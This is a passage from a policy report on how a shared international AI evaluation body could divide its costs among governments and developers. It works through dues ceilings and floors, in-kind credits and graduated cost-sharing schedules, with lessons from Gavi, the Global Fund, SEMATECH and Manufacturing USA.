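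National income is only a rough guide to how much a country benefits, but richer countries generally have more AI in use and more to lose if it fails. The income figures already exist, and a government would be unlikely to distort them to save a few million dollars.

### Ceilings and floors on a $40 million budget

Suppose eight governments, A to H, share the example body's budget by income, except that none pays more than 25 per cent or less than 1 per cent. A has 40 per cent of the group's income, so the ceiling cuts its share to 25. H has 0.5 per cent, so the floor raises its share to 1. Together they pay 26 per cent, which leaves 74 per cent for the other six. Those six have 59.5 per cent of the group's income, so each one's share rises by the same factor:

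74 ÷ 59.5 = 1.244

| Government | Share of income | Share of dues | Dues by income alone | Dues with ceiling and floor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | $16.0 million | $10.0 million | −$6.0 million |
| B | 20% | 24.9% | $8.0 million | $9.9 million | +$1.9 million |
| C | 12% | 14.9% | $4.8 million | $6.0 million | +$1.2 million |
| D | 10% | 12.4% | $4.0 million | $5.0 million | +$1.0 million |
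| E | 8% | 9.9% | $3.2 million | $4.0 million | +$0.8 million |
| F | 6% | 7.5% | $2.4 million | $3.0 million | +$0.6 million |
| G | 3.5% | 4.4% | $1.4 million | $1.7 million | +$0.3 million |
| H | 0.5% | 1% | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | +$0.2 million |

The ceiling saves A $6 million. H's minimum payment covers $200,000 of this, and B to G cover the other $5.8 million by paying about 24 per cent more than they would if dues depended on income alone. B has the strongest complaint, because it has half of A's income but pays almost the same dues.

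If the calculation had pushed B's share above 25 per cent, the members would have had to fix it at the ceiling too and recalculate the others' shares. This would happen with the UN's ceiling of 22 per cent. A and B would each pay 22 per cent, and C to G would pay about 39 per cent more than if shares were based on income alone.

In return, the smaller members get a body that depends less on A. If A left, the body would lose $10 million a year instead of $16 million. That would still be a serious loss, and the UN's experience suggests that a large payer would still have plenty of leverage under a ceiling in this range. The United States has repeatedly withheld dues to press for reforms, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). In April 2026, Washington told the UN that payment of US debts depended on cost cuts and on changes to counter Chinese influence.

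Members have to bargain over who covers the cost of a ceiling. In December 2000, the UN General Assembly lowered the ceiling on the American share from 25 to 22 per cent, and other countries' shares went up. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, gave about $34 million to cover the gap in the first year, which gave those countries time to budget for the increase. Members of an AI body could also phase in the higher shares.

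A might instead offer the missing $6 million as a voluntary contribution. The dues of B to G would then stay close to their income shares, but the body could safely spend the extra money only on optional projects, not on salaries. A ceiling on dues does not have to affect voting, since CERN gives each member one vote regardless of how much it pays.

Discounts for poorer members work by the same arithmetic. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *2025 年成员国经常预算会费分摊比额表* (2024) shows that 121 members qualified for a discount on the cost of nuclear inspections in 2025, 25 paid the base rate, and the other 32 paid more to make up the difference. The agency began phasing out the discount for some members in 2008. Discounts should be cheaper for an AI body, because one set of AI tests can serve every member, while nuclear inspectors have to visit sites in particular countries.

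The right floor depends on which countries the body wants to attract. With a floor of 1 per cent, H would owe $400,000, which is more than the body spends on one staff member. At the UN's minimum rate, H would owe $400, which might not cover the cost of collecting it. A body that wants poor countries as members could set the floor at roughly what it spends on meetings, documents and training for one more member.

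### What are an expert and donated computing worth?

Some governments would rather contribute staff or computing power than cash. If the body accepts these in place of dues, its members have to agree on what they are worth. If they overvalue one government's contribution, the others must cover the shortfall.

The safest rule is to credit a government's in-kind contribution at the amount of money it saves the evaluation body. A contribution therefore earns no credit unless it replaces something in the approved budget. The government's spending on the contribution and its list price are both poor measures of that saving.

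Suppose a government seconds a scientist to the body and keeps paying the scientist's full cost of $180,000 a year. The example budget allows $350,000 for such a post. The body still has to spend $50,000 on travel, equipment and security checks, so it saves $300,000 and credits the government with that amount. The credit exceeds the government's cost by $120,000, but no other member pays more as a result. The credit should roughly halve if the scientist leaves after six months, and it should be zero if the body had no vacancy to fill, regardless of the scientist's reputation.

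Seconded experts also expect to return to their own government, which may be promoting a developer that the body examines. The body should therefore choose each expert from several candidates and keep experts off evaluations where their government has an obvious stake.

Donated computing can be worth less to the body than its list price. For example, a government might provide credits with a list price of $4 million when the body could have bought the same computing for $2.5 million with a bulk discount. If the body uses only 60 per cent of the credits before they expire, it saves $1.5 million. Taking $4 million off the government's dues would then leave the body $2.5 million short in cash. Time on a national supercomputer is even harder to value, because the body might have to rewrite its software to use it, or a developer might refuse to put an unreleased model there.

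The members of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance on the value of each contribution. They supply most of the reactor as finished parts. A member receives a fixed credit for each part regardless of what the part costs to make, so the member pays for any overrun. This works for parts with detailed specifications and a long life. Computing prices change much faster, so an AI body would have to reset its values at least once a year.

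The body also needs to limit in-kind payment, because it can't pay salaries in computing credits. If each member could pay no more than 20 per cent of its dues in kind, the example body would receive at least $32 million in cash, enough to cover the $30 million it spends on everything except computing. The body should not count free credits from a developer towards any government's dues, because a government could then meet its obligation by asking a domestic company to donate them.

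### How the International Network pays for joint tests

The International Network seems to have avoided a cost-sharing formula by having each institute pay for the work it does. No known public figures show what its three joint testing exercises cost or how the institutes divided the expense. The lead institutes ran the models, so they probably paid for most of the computing, while the others paid their own staff. At the Network's launch, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million, but for research on the risks of AI-generated content rather than for joint tests.

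Having each institute pay for its own part of a joint test makes sense where each has something local to offer. Testing a model in several languages, for example, requires native speakers to check the answers, and a national institute can probably find them more cheaply than a central office could. But leading a test may be expensive. If the lead institute spent $500,000 on computing and tools, and nine others each spent $50,000 on staff time, the leader would bear 53 per cent of the cost. Taking turns as leader would even this out among rich members, but Kenya's institute could hardly afford to spend as much on its turn as Britain's.

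If the members ever want a common budget, they will have to guess what each now contributes, because there are no published accounts. They could fix this with little effort by publishing how many staff days and how much computing each institute puts into a joint test.

### Dues at the World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is not an evaluation body, but it is a useful case because its founding agreement creates an intergovernmental AI organisation with annual dues. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai a year later. 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists WAICO's priorities as helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries' needs with suppliers, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

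Сытник's *Интеллектуальное большинство* lists three sources of money for WAICO under its agreement: annual contributions, income from joint projects, and, if the member states' council approves, voluntary gifts from states, companies, individuals and others. The agreement doesn't limit how much one donor may give, require a public register of receipts, or set up a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. The council's approval is therefore the main protection against a dominant donor. An evaluation body with these rules could get most of its money from a developer it was testing if the council agreed.

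It isn't clear how WAICO will divide the annual contributions. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) wrote in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that who would pay was undefined. Сытник's account confirms that members will owe contributions but gives no formula. The organisation also has little experience of collecting them. WAICO had 38 signatories by August, but many had not finished ratifying the agreement in September. Russia's acceptance took effect only on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

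The UN scale would put most of the cost on China. No G7 or EU country has signed, and Russia and Brazil, two of the largest other economies in the group, each have a UN share of roughly a tenth of China's or less. A low ceiling would be hard to apply to such an unequal group. If China's share of the members' total were 75 per cent and a ceiling cut it to 25 per cent, the others would have to pay three times as much.

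China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and a weather-warning system for 30 states. These could be worth a lot to the recipients, but if WAICO let China deduct their value from its dues, the organisation could lose much of the cash it needs for its own staff.

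## How does a graduated cost-sharing schedule work?

A graduated cost-sharing schedule gradually shifts costs from the sponsor to the participants. The participants' bill usually grows much faster than their share because the budget is growing too. Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, has the most developed real schedule. Countries have mostly paid what Gavi asks, but Gavi has often given them more time, and vaccination fell in some countries after its support ended. In an AI evaluation body, developers' voluntary contributions should fall to zero, though developers could keep paying through a levy.

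### What the parties have to agree

| Term | What it settles | Choice in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | Who pays what in the first year | Developers 80%, governments 20% |
| End point | What the sponsor still pays at the end | Nothing |
| Pace | How fast the shares change | 10 percentage points a year |
| Trigger | What sets off each change | The calendar |
| Budget growth | Who pays when the body costs more | Both sides, in proportion to their shares |
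| Penalty for default | What a participant loses by not paying | Not yet settled |

A calendar date is the simplest trigger and gives finance ministries time to plan, but it takes effect whether or not anyone is ready. The Global Fund, which pays for work against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, used this kind of trigger in a letter allocating money to South Africa for 2026 to 2028. It said that the next round would be the country's last for HIV and tuberculosis (Global Fund, 2026).

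National income reflects a country's ability to pay more closely, but it is a volatile trigger. If a country's income is $2,000 per person and grows by 4 per cent a year, it will pass a fixed threshold of $2,300 after four years, or after eight years if the threshold rises by 2 per cent a year. A sharp fall in the country's currency could then push its income back below the threshold.

The parties could also wait for a milestone, such as ten governments joining or a new law taking effect. A milestone can show that the body is ready, but participants who benefit from the subsidy have a reason to delay the milestone, so it needs a deadline.

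### The eight-year example

Suppose developers start by paying 80 per cent of the example body's $40 million budget, and their share falls by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches zero after eight years. If the budget grows by 10 per cent a year, the governments' bill in millions of dollars after *t* years is:

40 × 1.1^*t* × (0.2 + 0.1 × *t*)

The governments' bill rises nearly elevenfold, from $8 million to $85.7 million. Their share of the budget grows fivefold, from 20 to 100 per cent, while the budget itself grows by a factor of about 2.14.

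The percentage rise in any one year is:

1.1 × (this year's share ÷ last year's share) − 1

The governments' bill rises by 65 per cent in the first year, when their share goes from 20 to 30 per cent, but by only 22 per cent in the last year, when it goes from 90 to 100 per cent. They therefore face the steepest rise when the body has had the least time to show that it is useful.

A constant-growth schedule avoids this by raising the bill by the same percentage every year. The rate that leads to the same final bill is:

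(85.7 ÷ 8)^(1/8) − 1 = 34.5 per cent

A stepped schedule keeps the share constant for a few years, then raises it in one step. The table compares the three designs, with the stepped schedule rising by 20 percentage points every two years. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Budget | Linear share | Linear bill | Yearly rise, linear | Stepped bill | Constant-growth share | Constant-growth bill |
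|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 20% | 8.0 | – | 8.0 | 20% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 30% | 13.2 | 65% | 8.8 | 24% | 10.8 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 40% | 19.4 | 47% | 19.4 | 30% | 14.5 |
| 3 | 53.2 | 50% | 26.6 | 38% | 21.3 | 37% | 19.5 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 60% | 35.1 | 32% | 35.1 | 45% | 26.2 |
| 5 | 64.4 | 70% | 45.1 | 28% | 38.7 | 55% | 35.2 |
| 6 | 70.9 | 80% | 56.7 | 26% | 56.7 | 67% | 47.4 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 90% | 70.2 | 24% | 62.4 | 82% | 63.7 |
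| 8 | 85.7 | 100% | 85.7 | 22% | 85.7 | 100% | 85.7 |

The same designs work with other numbers. If *s* is the participants' starting share and the schedule lasts *T* years, their share after *t* years is:

- Linear: *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t* ÷ *T*
- Constant growth: *s*^(1 − *t* ÷ *T*)
- Income-triggered: *s* until income passes the threshold, and then either of the formulas above, counting from that year

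For a stepped schedule, the parties simply list the shares. To get the bill, they multiply the share by that year's budget.

A stepped schedule suits governments that fix their budgets for two or three years at a time. But the first step raises the bill from $8.8 million to $19.4 million, and a new government could easily refuse a rise that large.

Constant growth is smoother in percentage terms, but its largest dollar increase comes in the final year, when governments would have to find an extra $22 million, compared with $15.6 million under the linear schedule. Developers would also remain the majority funders for longer, paying 55 per cent of the budget in year 4 rather than 40 per cent. Over the whole period, developers would pay $49 million more than under the linear schedule, and governments would pay that much less.

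The linear schedule is probably better for an evaluation body. Its first increase is $5.2 million, or $650,000 for each of eight governments, though it looks large as a percentage.

### When the budget grows faster than planned

The 10 per cent growth rate is an assumption, and AI evaluation costs could easily grow faster. If the computing bill doubles every year, as in the earlier projection, the example body's budget reaches $74.4 million after two years, and the governments' 40 per cent share is $29.8 million, not $19.4 million. A schedule that fixes only percentages commits finance ministries to sums they can't predict, so the schedule should also cap yearly budget growth unless the members vote for more.

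Developers might prefer to promise fixed sums, starting at $32 million and falling by $4 million a year. The governments would then have to cover all the growth, and their bill would double in the first year, from $8 million to $16 million.

Developers can also break a schedule, because the subsidy is still at their discretion. Under the linear schedule, they would pay about $183 million in total. They could put that money into an irrevocable trust at the start, as Meta did with its first payment for the Oversight Board, and the trustees could release it year by year. Developers then couldn't suddenly withdraw the money, though the trust would need more if costs exceeded the plan.

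### How Gavi raises a country's share

Gavi started in 2000 with money from governments, foundations and companies. Since 2008, it has required every country that applies for a new vaccine to pay part of the cost. Gavi's *Co-financing Policy* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, sets out what countries owe, and its *Politique d’éligibilité et de transition* (2025) explains when they move from one phase to the next.

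| Phase | Which countries are in it | What they pay for routine vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self-financing | Those at or below the World Bank's low-income line | Usually $0.20 a dose, with no yearly rise |
| Preparatory transition | Those above that line that don't yet meet the tests for the next phase | A share of the price that grows by 15% a year, up to 80% |
| Accelerated transition | Those with income above Gavi's threshold that already pay at least 35% | A share that rises in equal steps to 100% |
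| Fully self-financing | Those that have finished accelerated transition | The full price |

Gavi thus combines a flat charge, growth at a constant percentage and a linear rise, and chooses between them mainly by a country's income. The 15 per cent increase applies to the country's existing share, so a country paying 20 per cent would pay 23 per cent the next year. A country that began at 10 per cent would take nine years to reach 35 per cent.

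Gavi's income threshold for 2026 is $2,300 per person. To enter accelerated transition, a country must exceed the threshold both in its latest figures and on average over three years, so one good year isn't enough. If its income rose by more than 30 per cent in any of the last five years, it gets two extra years in the preparatory phase. Accelerated transition then lasts eight years, or 12 for small island states. During the first year in a new phase, the country generally keeps paying under the previous phase's rules.

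A country in accelerated transition can still add vaccines, but it pays a large share of a new vaccine's cost from the start, 40 per cent if it applies in the second year and 80 per cent in the sixth. This stops a country from using early subsidies to build a programme it can't afford later. An AI body could likewise charge members their current share of the cost of any new testing programme, rather than the lower share they started with.

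The penalties for default get harsher with time. A country that hasn't paid by the end of the year can't get approval for new vaccines, and Gavi may suspend grants for its health system. After more than a year in default, it loses support for the vaccine it hasn't paid for, unless Gavi's board makes an exception. Gavi still helps with outbreaks, because refusing would endanger people in other countries too. To leave default, a country must agree on a payment plan and pay the current year's bill plus a first instalment of its arrears.

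Gavi can waive a country's payments for up to three years during a war or disaster, and can slow the increases during a severe fiscal crisis. A country whose income falls back below the threshold regains support and pays no more than 80 per cent of the price of its vaccines. By Gavi's count, 19 countries had become fully self-financing by 2022, but two of them, Angola and Timor-Leste, became eligible again in 2026.

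### Have countries paid?

Gavi (2026) reported to its board in July that every country without a humanitarian waiver had met its co-financing obligations for 2025, although the total due had risen by 18 per cent in a year. However, according to a footnote, South Sudan had only promised to pay the rest of its bill, and the World Bank was going to pay the rest of Somalia's. Gavi's *What is co-financing?* puts countries' payments for 2025 at a record $302 million.

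A schedule that raises countries' bills every year can be expected to produce record payments, so a record doesn't show that countries are spending more on health overall. According to *Collectively achieving primary health care and educational goals through school-based platforms*, many governments took money from other health programmes to pay Gavi. Similarly, a ministry could pay its dues to a shared AI evaluation body by cutting its own evaluation institute, which might leave the world with no more testing than before.

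*Getting ready for reduced donor dependency* analysed payments by 64 countries between 2008 and 2019. Countries with heavier debt repayments had more trouble clearing their arrears. Rising inflation also seemed to make this harder, but the estimate was barely statistically significant. These findings suggest that default often has more to do with a country's finances than with its opinion of the programme.

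The bills can grow as fast as those in the eight-year example. Nguyen (2025), in *Sustainable finance for immunization and Gavi transition*, showed that Côte d'Ivoire owed $2.9 million in 2022, when it entered accelerated transition, and about $12 million in 2025. It is projected to owe about $35 million in 2030, when it is due to pay for everything itself. That is a twelvefold rise in eight years, or about 36 per cent a year, partly because the number of vaccine programmes will have grown from six to nine.

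Governments don't always foresee such increases. Gavi reviewed 30 applications from 2024 for new vaccines and found that only 40 per cent considered how much the budget would need to rise. The application forms didn't require a forecast, so some governments may have made one elsewhere. Still, an AI body would be wise to show members the full eight-year cost before they vote for a new kind of test.

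### Vaccination after support ended

*Evaluating Country Performance After Transitioning From Gavi Assistance* (Kolesar, Spruk and Tsheten, 2023) studied eight countries that stopped receiving Gavi's money between 2005 and 2017. It compared each one with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of countries that were still receiving support and had previously followed a similar path. The gap between the country and its synthetic control is an estimate of what changed when support ended.

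China and Guyana did better than their synthetic versions, and Albania, Bhutan and Georgia did about as well as expected. Bosnia and Herzegovina did much worse. Its measles vaccination rate fell from 90 per cent in the last year of support to 68 per cent in 2020, about 25 percentage points below its synthetic version. Ukraine's rate fell sharply and then partly recovered, but was still about 12 points below its synthetic version in 2020. Kolesar and colleagues describe Turkmenistan's vaccination record as a success, but they also found a statistically significant fall in its coverage with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

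Money was only part of the reason for the failures. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, parents had lost trust in vaccines and clinics were short of staff. Ukraine was in a political crisis, and rumours about unsafe vaccines were spreading there. Vaccination was already unstable or falling in both countries before Gavi left, and Kolesar and colleagues suggest reviewing the exit date when such warning signs appear. They also found that countries with stable politics and effective governments generally did better.

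A more recent count from Gavi is less encouraging. Ten of the countries it used to support had kept coverage with the same combined vaccine at or above the 2019 level, while seven had not. The pandemic accounts for some of this, since average coverage in the countries Gavi still supported was also a percentage point lower in 2024 than in 2019.

Neither result shows how much a gradual exit helps, because China and Turkmenistan lost Gavi support in 2005 and Ukraine in 2008, before Gavi's cost-sharing rules could have prepared them. The study is better evidence about the effects of losing a sponsor than about the schedule.

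### Extensions and changes to the rules

Nigeria was supposed to stop receiving Gavi support in 2021, but Gavi's board gave it seven more years, at a time when 4.3 million Nigerian children had not had all their vaccines (Adepoju, 2018, *Gavi officially extends support for Nigeria to 2028*). According to DCVMN (2025), a network of vaccine manufacturers, the board feared for the programme's survival and the health of the wider region.

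The new date then came into doubt too. Pharos Global Health (2026) describes several problems that coincided. The cost projections were uncertain, and officials had not shared the underlying assumptions across the government. Tax collection was weak, and the economy had shrunk in dollar terms. Nigeria was also about to introduce a malaria vaccine that requires four doses per child.

By July 2026, Gavi listed Nigeria in the preparatory phase, which has no fixed end date. Gavi had calculated that this change would reduce what Nigeria owed in 2030 from about $135 million under the country's special arrangement to about $95 million for routine vaccines.

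Gavi's auditors noted that India and Papua New Guinea, like Nigeria, had special arrangements. Saxenian, Hecht and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming challenges to sustainable immunization financing*, named the Republic of Congo as one of five countries where Gavi was piloting plans for an orderly exit. Twelve years later, the country was still in accelerated transition.

Gavi has also relaxed the rules for everyone. In 2023 it lengthened accelerated transition from five years to eight. It then raised the income threshold to $2,300, compared with the $1,810 that *Are we ready to transition from the Global Alliance for Vaccines* gives for 2024. According to a Gavi board paper, the new model was meant to reduce the risk of default and slow the growth of countries' bills. These changes were sensible responses to real problems, but each gave countries more reason to expect that Gavi would move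 their deadlines too.

The sponsor can also run short of money. When donors left Gavi about $3 billion below its target, its board withdrew some of the relief it had approved for new vaccines only months before, according to Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi’s board trying to fill the gaps*. Governments that had planned around that relief had to revise their budgets. Gavi could make this change because it sets its own schedule. An AI body's founding agreement could require both sides to consent to changes.

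### The Global Fund's approach

The Global Fund doesn't set a country's share of a price. It asks the country to increase its own health spending and holds back part of the grant until the country commits to doing so. Under the policy that the Global Fund (2024) adopted, at least 15 per cent of a country's allocation depends on this. For most countries, the minimum for 2026 to 2028 is:

previous commitment + (7.5 or 15 per cent × new allocation)

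The lower rate applies to low-income countries. The increase depends on the size of the grant, not on what the country already spends, so it affects countries very differently. According to figures the Global Fund (2026) published in August, South Africa must add $60 million to a commitment of about $4.7 billion, a rise of 1.3 per cent. Sierra Leone must add $8.2 million to a commitment of $6.7 million, more than doubling it.

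The formula has no end point, so the Global Fund sets exit dates separately. If a country breaks its commitment, the Global Fund can cut the grant by up to the amount it made conditional on that commitment. This penalty is simpler than Gavi's, but it takes money from a health programme that is already short of funds.

The Global Fund's most useful lesson for an AI body is to get finance ministries to back their governments' commitments. Its *Transition and Co-financing* (2026) requires a letter of commitment, in most cases endorsed by the finance ministry, before the Fund approves a grant. The Global Fund reports that these letters have clarified what each government owes. In AI, the officials who join a shared body will often come from a science or technology ministry, which can't promise eight years of rising payments without the treasury's agreement.

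### Where the comparison with vaccines breaks down

Vaccines have a price per dose, so Gavi converts each country's bill into a number of doses. A country that wants to spend less can choose a cheaper vaccine or put off a new one. An evaluation body's costs, however, hardly change when one more government reads the results, and the body can't scale back a warning about a dangerous model in proportion to a government's unpaid dues.

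The benefits of vaccination are also easier to see at home. If a health minister stops paying for vaccines, local clinics run out and children fall ill. The benefits of testing a model spread to every country that uses it, including those that pay nothing, and successful testing often has no visible result. A finance minister will therefore find it much easier to cut funding for testing than for vaccines.

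An AI evaluation body would find default harder to punish than Gavi does, because Gavi can withhold a vaccine from one country without affecting the others. The AI body could take away a defaulting country's vote, staff placements and access to full technical findings, but it should still send that country urgent warnings, much as Gavi still helps defaulting countries with outbreaks. Avoiding those penalties may not be worth several million dollars a year to a rich government.

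One member's default also raises everyone else's bill. Suppose a government responsible for a fifth of the dues stops paying in year 5 of the linear schedule, when the other members' bills are already due to rise by 28 per cent. Covering the gap would raise those higher bills by another 25 per cent, for a total increase of 60 per cent in a single year. A reserve could spread the increase over several years.

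An income trigger makes sense for Gavi because its countries start out poor. Most governments that run AI evaluation institutes are already rich but lack the will to pay, so fixed dates for raising their contributions suit them better. Kenya, however, belongs to the International Network and is also in Gavi's preparatory phase. Members like Kenya could have a separate income test, with richer members covering the difference.

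The largest difference is in the sponsor's motives. Gavi gains nothing if a country's vaccination programme is lenient with anyone, so extending its support costs money but doesn't compromise the programme. Developers are paying for an examination of their own products, so every extension would prolong the conflict of interest that the schedule is supposed to end. An AI body should therefore be slower than Gavi to grant governments more time, and could let those struggling to pay borrow from a reserve before it asked developers for more money.

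ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft paper, suggests copying Gavi's rising cost shares for an alliance that would give poorer countries access to AI computing. The model suits computing access better than evaluation, because computing has a price per hour and an alliance can cut off a country that doesn't pay.

One of Gavi's arrangements would be valuable in evaluation, though. Several vaccine manufacturers have promised to keep offering former Gavi countries prices close to Gavi's for a limited time. An AI evaluation body will still need access to developers' models after the developers stop funding it, so its agreement with them should guarantee that access separately, and for longer than the subsidy lasts.

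### Should the developers' share fall to zero?

The discretionary part of developers' funding should fall to zero, because the body could lose it by publishing bad news. A remaining share of 10 per cent would matter less than 80 per cent, but in the example it would still be $8.6 million of the final budget, enough to pay about 24 of the body's staff at the starting rate of $350,000 each.

A levy would keep developers paying, so taxpayers wouldn't have to cover everything, and the schedule would be much easier for governments to meet. In year 3 of the linear schedule, governments and developers each pay half. If a levy replaced the developers' half from year 4, the subsidy would end four years early and the governments' bill would rise by only 10 per cent a year. It would reach $42.9 million in year 8, half of what they would otherwise owe. The levy would also raise $42.9 million that year,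 about 0.006 per cent of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

One argument for having governments pay the full cost is that the public benefits from testing. Another is that they would have more reason to watch how the body spends its money. But $85.7 million a year is a lot to ask of governments when countries that don't pay also benefit. Governments that struggle to raise it may turn back to developers for voluntary help, which would be worse than a levy.

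The main risk is that governments never pass the levy. Legislation may take years, and governments have little reason to hurry while developers are still paying voluntarily. The schedule should keep cutting the subsidy by 10 percentage points a year whether or not a levy is in force, and switch to the lower government share only once the levy money comes in. Governments that delay would then face higher dues each year.

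Governments might also treat the levy as a chance to pay less themselves. The spending condition on the FDA's drug fees is a good model for preventing this. An AI body could allow levy money to replace the developers' subsidy but not the dues that governments had already agreed to pay.

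## Have shared institutions outlasted their first sponsor's money?

Many shared institutions have outlasted their first sponsor's money, but mostly by finding other public money. Of the four cases below, only SEMATECH, an American research consortium of computer chip makers, seems to have run on its members' payments alone, and only for about five years. The others are Manufacturing USA, a network of institutes that develop manufacturing technology; the Engineering Research Centers, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds at universities for a limited period; and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), through which governments and experts worked together on AI policy. Like a shared evaluation body, all four pooled money or staff for work that few members would have done alone, but none of them judged its members' products.

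| Case | What the sponsor paid | Planned replacement | Actual replacement | Change in the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | $848 million over nine years, about half the total | Members' payments | Payments from American and foreign members, then state grants as well | From helping the whole American industry to helping members |
| Manufacturing USA | About $615 million in baseline funding from 2019 to 2023 | Dues, services and project income within five to seven years | Renewed awards and other federal money | More federal projects, and deep cuts at one institute when funding lapsed |
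| Engineering Research Centers | Roughly $1.4 million to $4 million a year per centre for 10 or 11 years | Industry, universities and other grants | A mix of these, usually adding up to less | More short-term research and less outreach |
| GPAI | About C$15 million over five years for the Montreal centre, plus other host governments' support | Support from more members | A merger with the OECD's AI work | Experts' projects became part of a larger organisation's programme |

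### SEMATECH

In 1987, 14 American companies with 80 per cent of the country's chip-making capacity founded SEMATECH because they were losing their market to Japanese rivals. Congress allowed the Defense Department to pay up to half of SEMATECH's research costs, at an expected $100 million a year for five years. The payments lasted nine years, according to the US Government Accountability Office's 2019 report *Advanced Manufacturing*. By the end, the government had invested $848 million and the members $863 million, according to SEMATECH's final report to the Defense Department (SEMATECH, 1997).

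In 1992 the Defense Department proposed ending SEMATECH's reserved funding and paying for individual projects instead, but the members wanted federal support to continue, according to GAO's *Federal Research*. In 1994, when American chip makers were again ahead of the Japanese, SEMATECH's board voted to give up federal money. GAO said in *SEMATECH Enhanced Disclosure* (1995) that the accounts should disclose the decision because it would significantly affect revenue and the number of members.

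The members were well placed to take over because they already paid half the budget. They could double their payments to maintain it, or accept a budget half the size. The governments in the previous section's eight-year example have a much harder task because they start by paying only 20 per cent of the budget.

SEMATECH's purpose changed as its federal money ended. Its 1987 mission was to make the American chip industry capable of leading the world in manufacturing. Much of its early work improved equipment that suppliers sold to both members and non-members, so companies that paid nothing also benefited. The 1997 report accepted this for the years of federal funding, but said that a wholly private SEMATECH had to emphasise its members' competitive advantage. The board had already rewritten the mission in 1996 to say that members would "create shared competitive advantage". The change also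 freed SEMATECH from federal audits.

SEMATECH then admitted foreign companies. Commerce Department officials later told GAO that SEMATECH had come to focus on the industry's success instead of American competitiveness. But former SEMATECH officials said that foreign members gave American firms quick access to new technology from abroad and helped the industry agree on standards.

SEMATECH soon received public money again, this time from states competing for chip research. New York had committed $160 million to an earlier partnership in Albany, and in 2008 it approved a $300 million grant that SEMATECH was to match, according to Nanowerk's *State board approves $300M Sematech funding* (2008). Together, the two sums equal more than half of what the federal government had paid. NY CREATES's *International SEMATECH announces it will establish its next generation 300 millimeter computer* gives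 a higher figure, $210 million, for the state's share of the earlier partnership. Texas also paid to keep SEMATECH, as Area Development's *Sematech Moves Two Chip Programs to Albany, New York* (2010) reported. A 60-person evaluation body would not bring a region anything like a chip industry, so states are unlikely to compete for one in the same way.

SEMATECH lost its largest funders in 2015. Intel, a founder and the leading financial supporter, left after giving the required two years' notice. Intel said it could achieve its goals through other organisations, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Week In Review*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* reported that Samsung and TSMC also pulled out, and that in May a New York state university absorbed what remained. SemiWiki's *Rumor that Intel has quit Sematech confirmed by website?* suggested that mergers and growth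 had left three or four giant companies, each able to spend hundreds of millions on a project alone.

SEMATECH continued for more than 18 years after its federal funding ended. But an AI body that relied on developers for money would start with the problem SEMATECH had at the end, when it depended on a few very large companies that could each afford to work alone.

### Manufacturing USA

Congress established Manufacturing USA, a network of institutes, in 2014. Each institute works on one technology, such as 3D printing or robotics, and has companies and universities as members. Its sponsor, the Department of Commerce, Defense or Energy, provides "baseline" funding for its operations. The institute typically has to match this funding with money or goods from non-federal sources. In a 2013 plan, the government expected institutes to support themselves within five to seven years.

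That deadline didn't hold. In 2019 Congress allowed Commerce and Energy to renew their awards, while the Defense Department considers its institutes exempt from the law. GAO's *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025) reports that of the 14 institutes that existed in 2019, 12 had received renewed awards by December 2024 and a 13th was about to. The award for the last one, REMADE, which works on recycling materials, ends in 2026, and the Energy Department had decided not to renew it. None of the 14 had permanently stopped receiving money from its sponsor. The programme's 2024 strategic plan replaced the goal of making institutes "financially sustainable" with one about building long-term support in their communities.

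GAO asked all 17 institutes that existed by 2024 where their money came from. The table adds up the amounts they reported for fiscal years 2019 to 2023, in millions of 2023 dollars.

| Source | Commerce (1 institute) | Defense (9) | Energy (7) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's baseline funding | 46.2 (21%) | 417.6 (25%) | 150.8 (57%) | 614.6 (29%) |
| Other federal money | 104.9 (48%) | 1,054.2 (64%) | 23.6 (9%) | 1,182.7 (55%) |
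| Members' dues and other payments | 31.1 (14%) | 60.8 (4%) | 55.2 (21%) | 147.1 (7%) |
| States, foundations, services and other | 36.6 (17%) | 122.6 (7%) | 33.7 (13%) | 192.9 (9%) |

These sources add up to about $2.1 billion, while GAO's separate yearly totals come to about $2.5 billion, so the shares are approximate. The gap is too small to change the main result, which is that federal agencies supplied roughly five-sixths of the money and members supplied very little. These figures exclude donated goods and services, such as the software licences worth $30.2 million that one institute received.

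Dues alone brought in $94.7 million over the five years, or about $7,200 per member per year. At that rate, the $40 million example body would need dues from more than 5,500 members. The institutes' total membership grew from about 2,200 in 2019 to about 3,150 in 2023, but seven of the institutes had made membership cheaper.

Most institutes became less dependent on baseline funding. At the Defense institutes, however, federal money other than baseline funding rose from 32 per cent of income in 2019 to 83 per cent in 2023. One award of about $350 million, to build factories that make materials from living cells, accounted for nearly half of their 2023 income. Without it, that share would still have been about two-thirds. Manufacturing USA (2025) reported that its institutes attracted $2.40 for every dollar of baseline funding, but that figure includes federal money, so it doesn't measure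 independence from the government.

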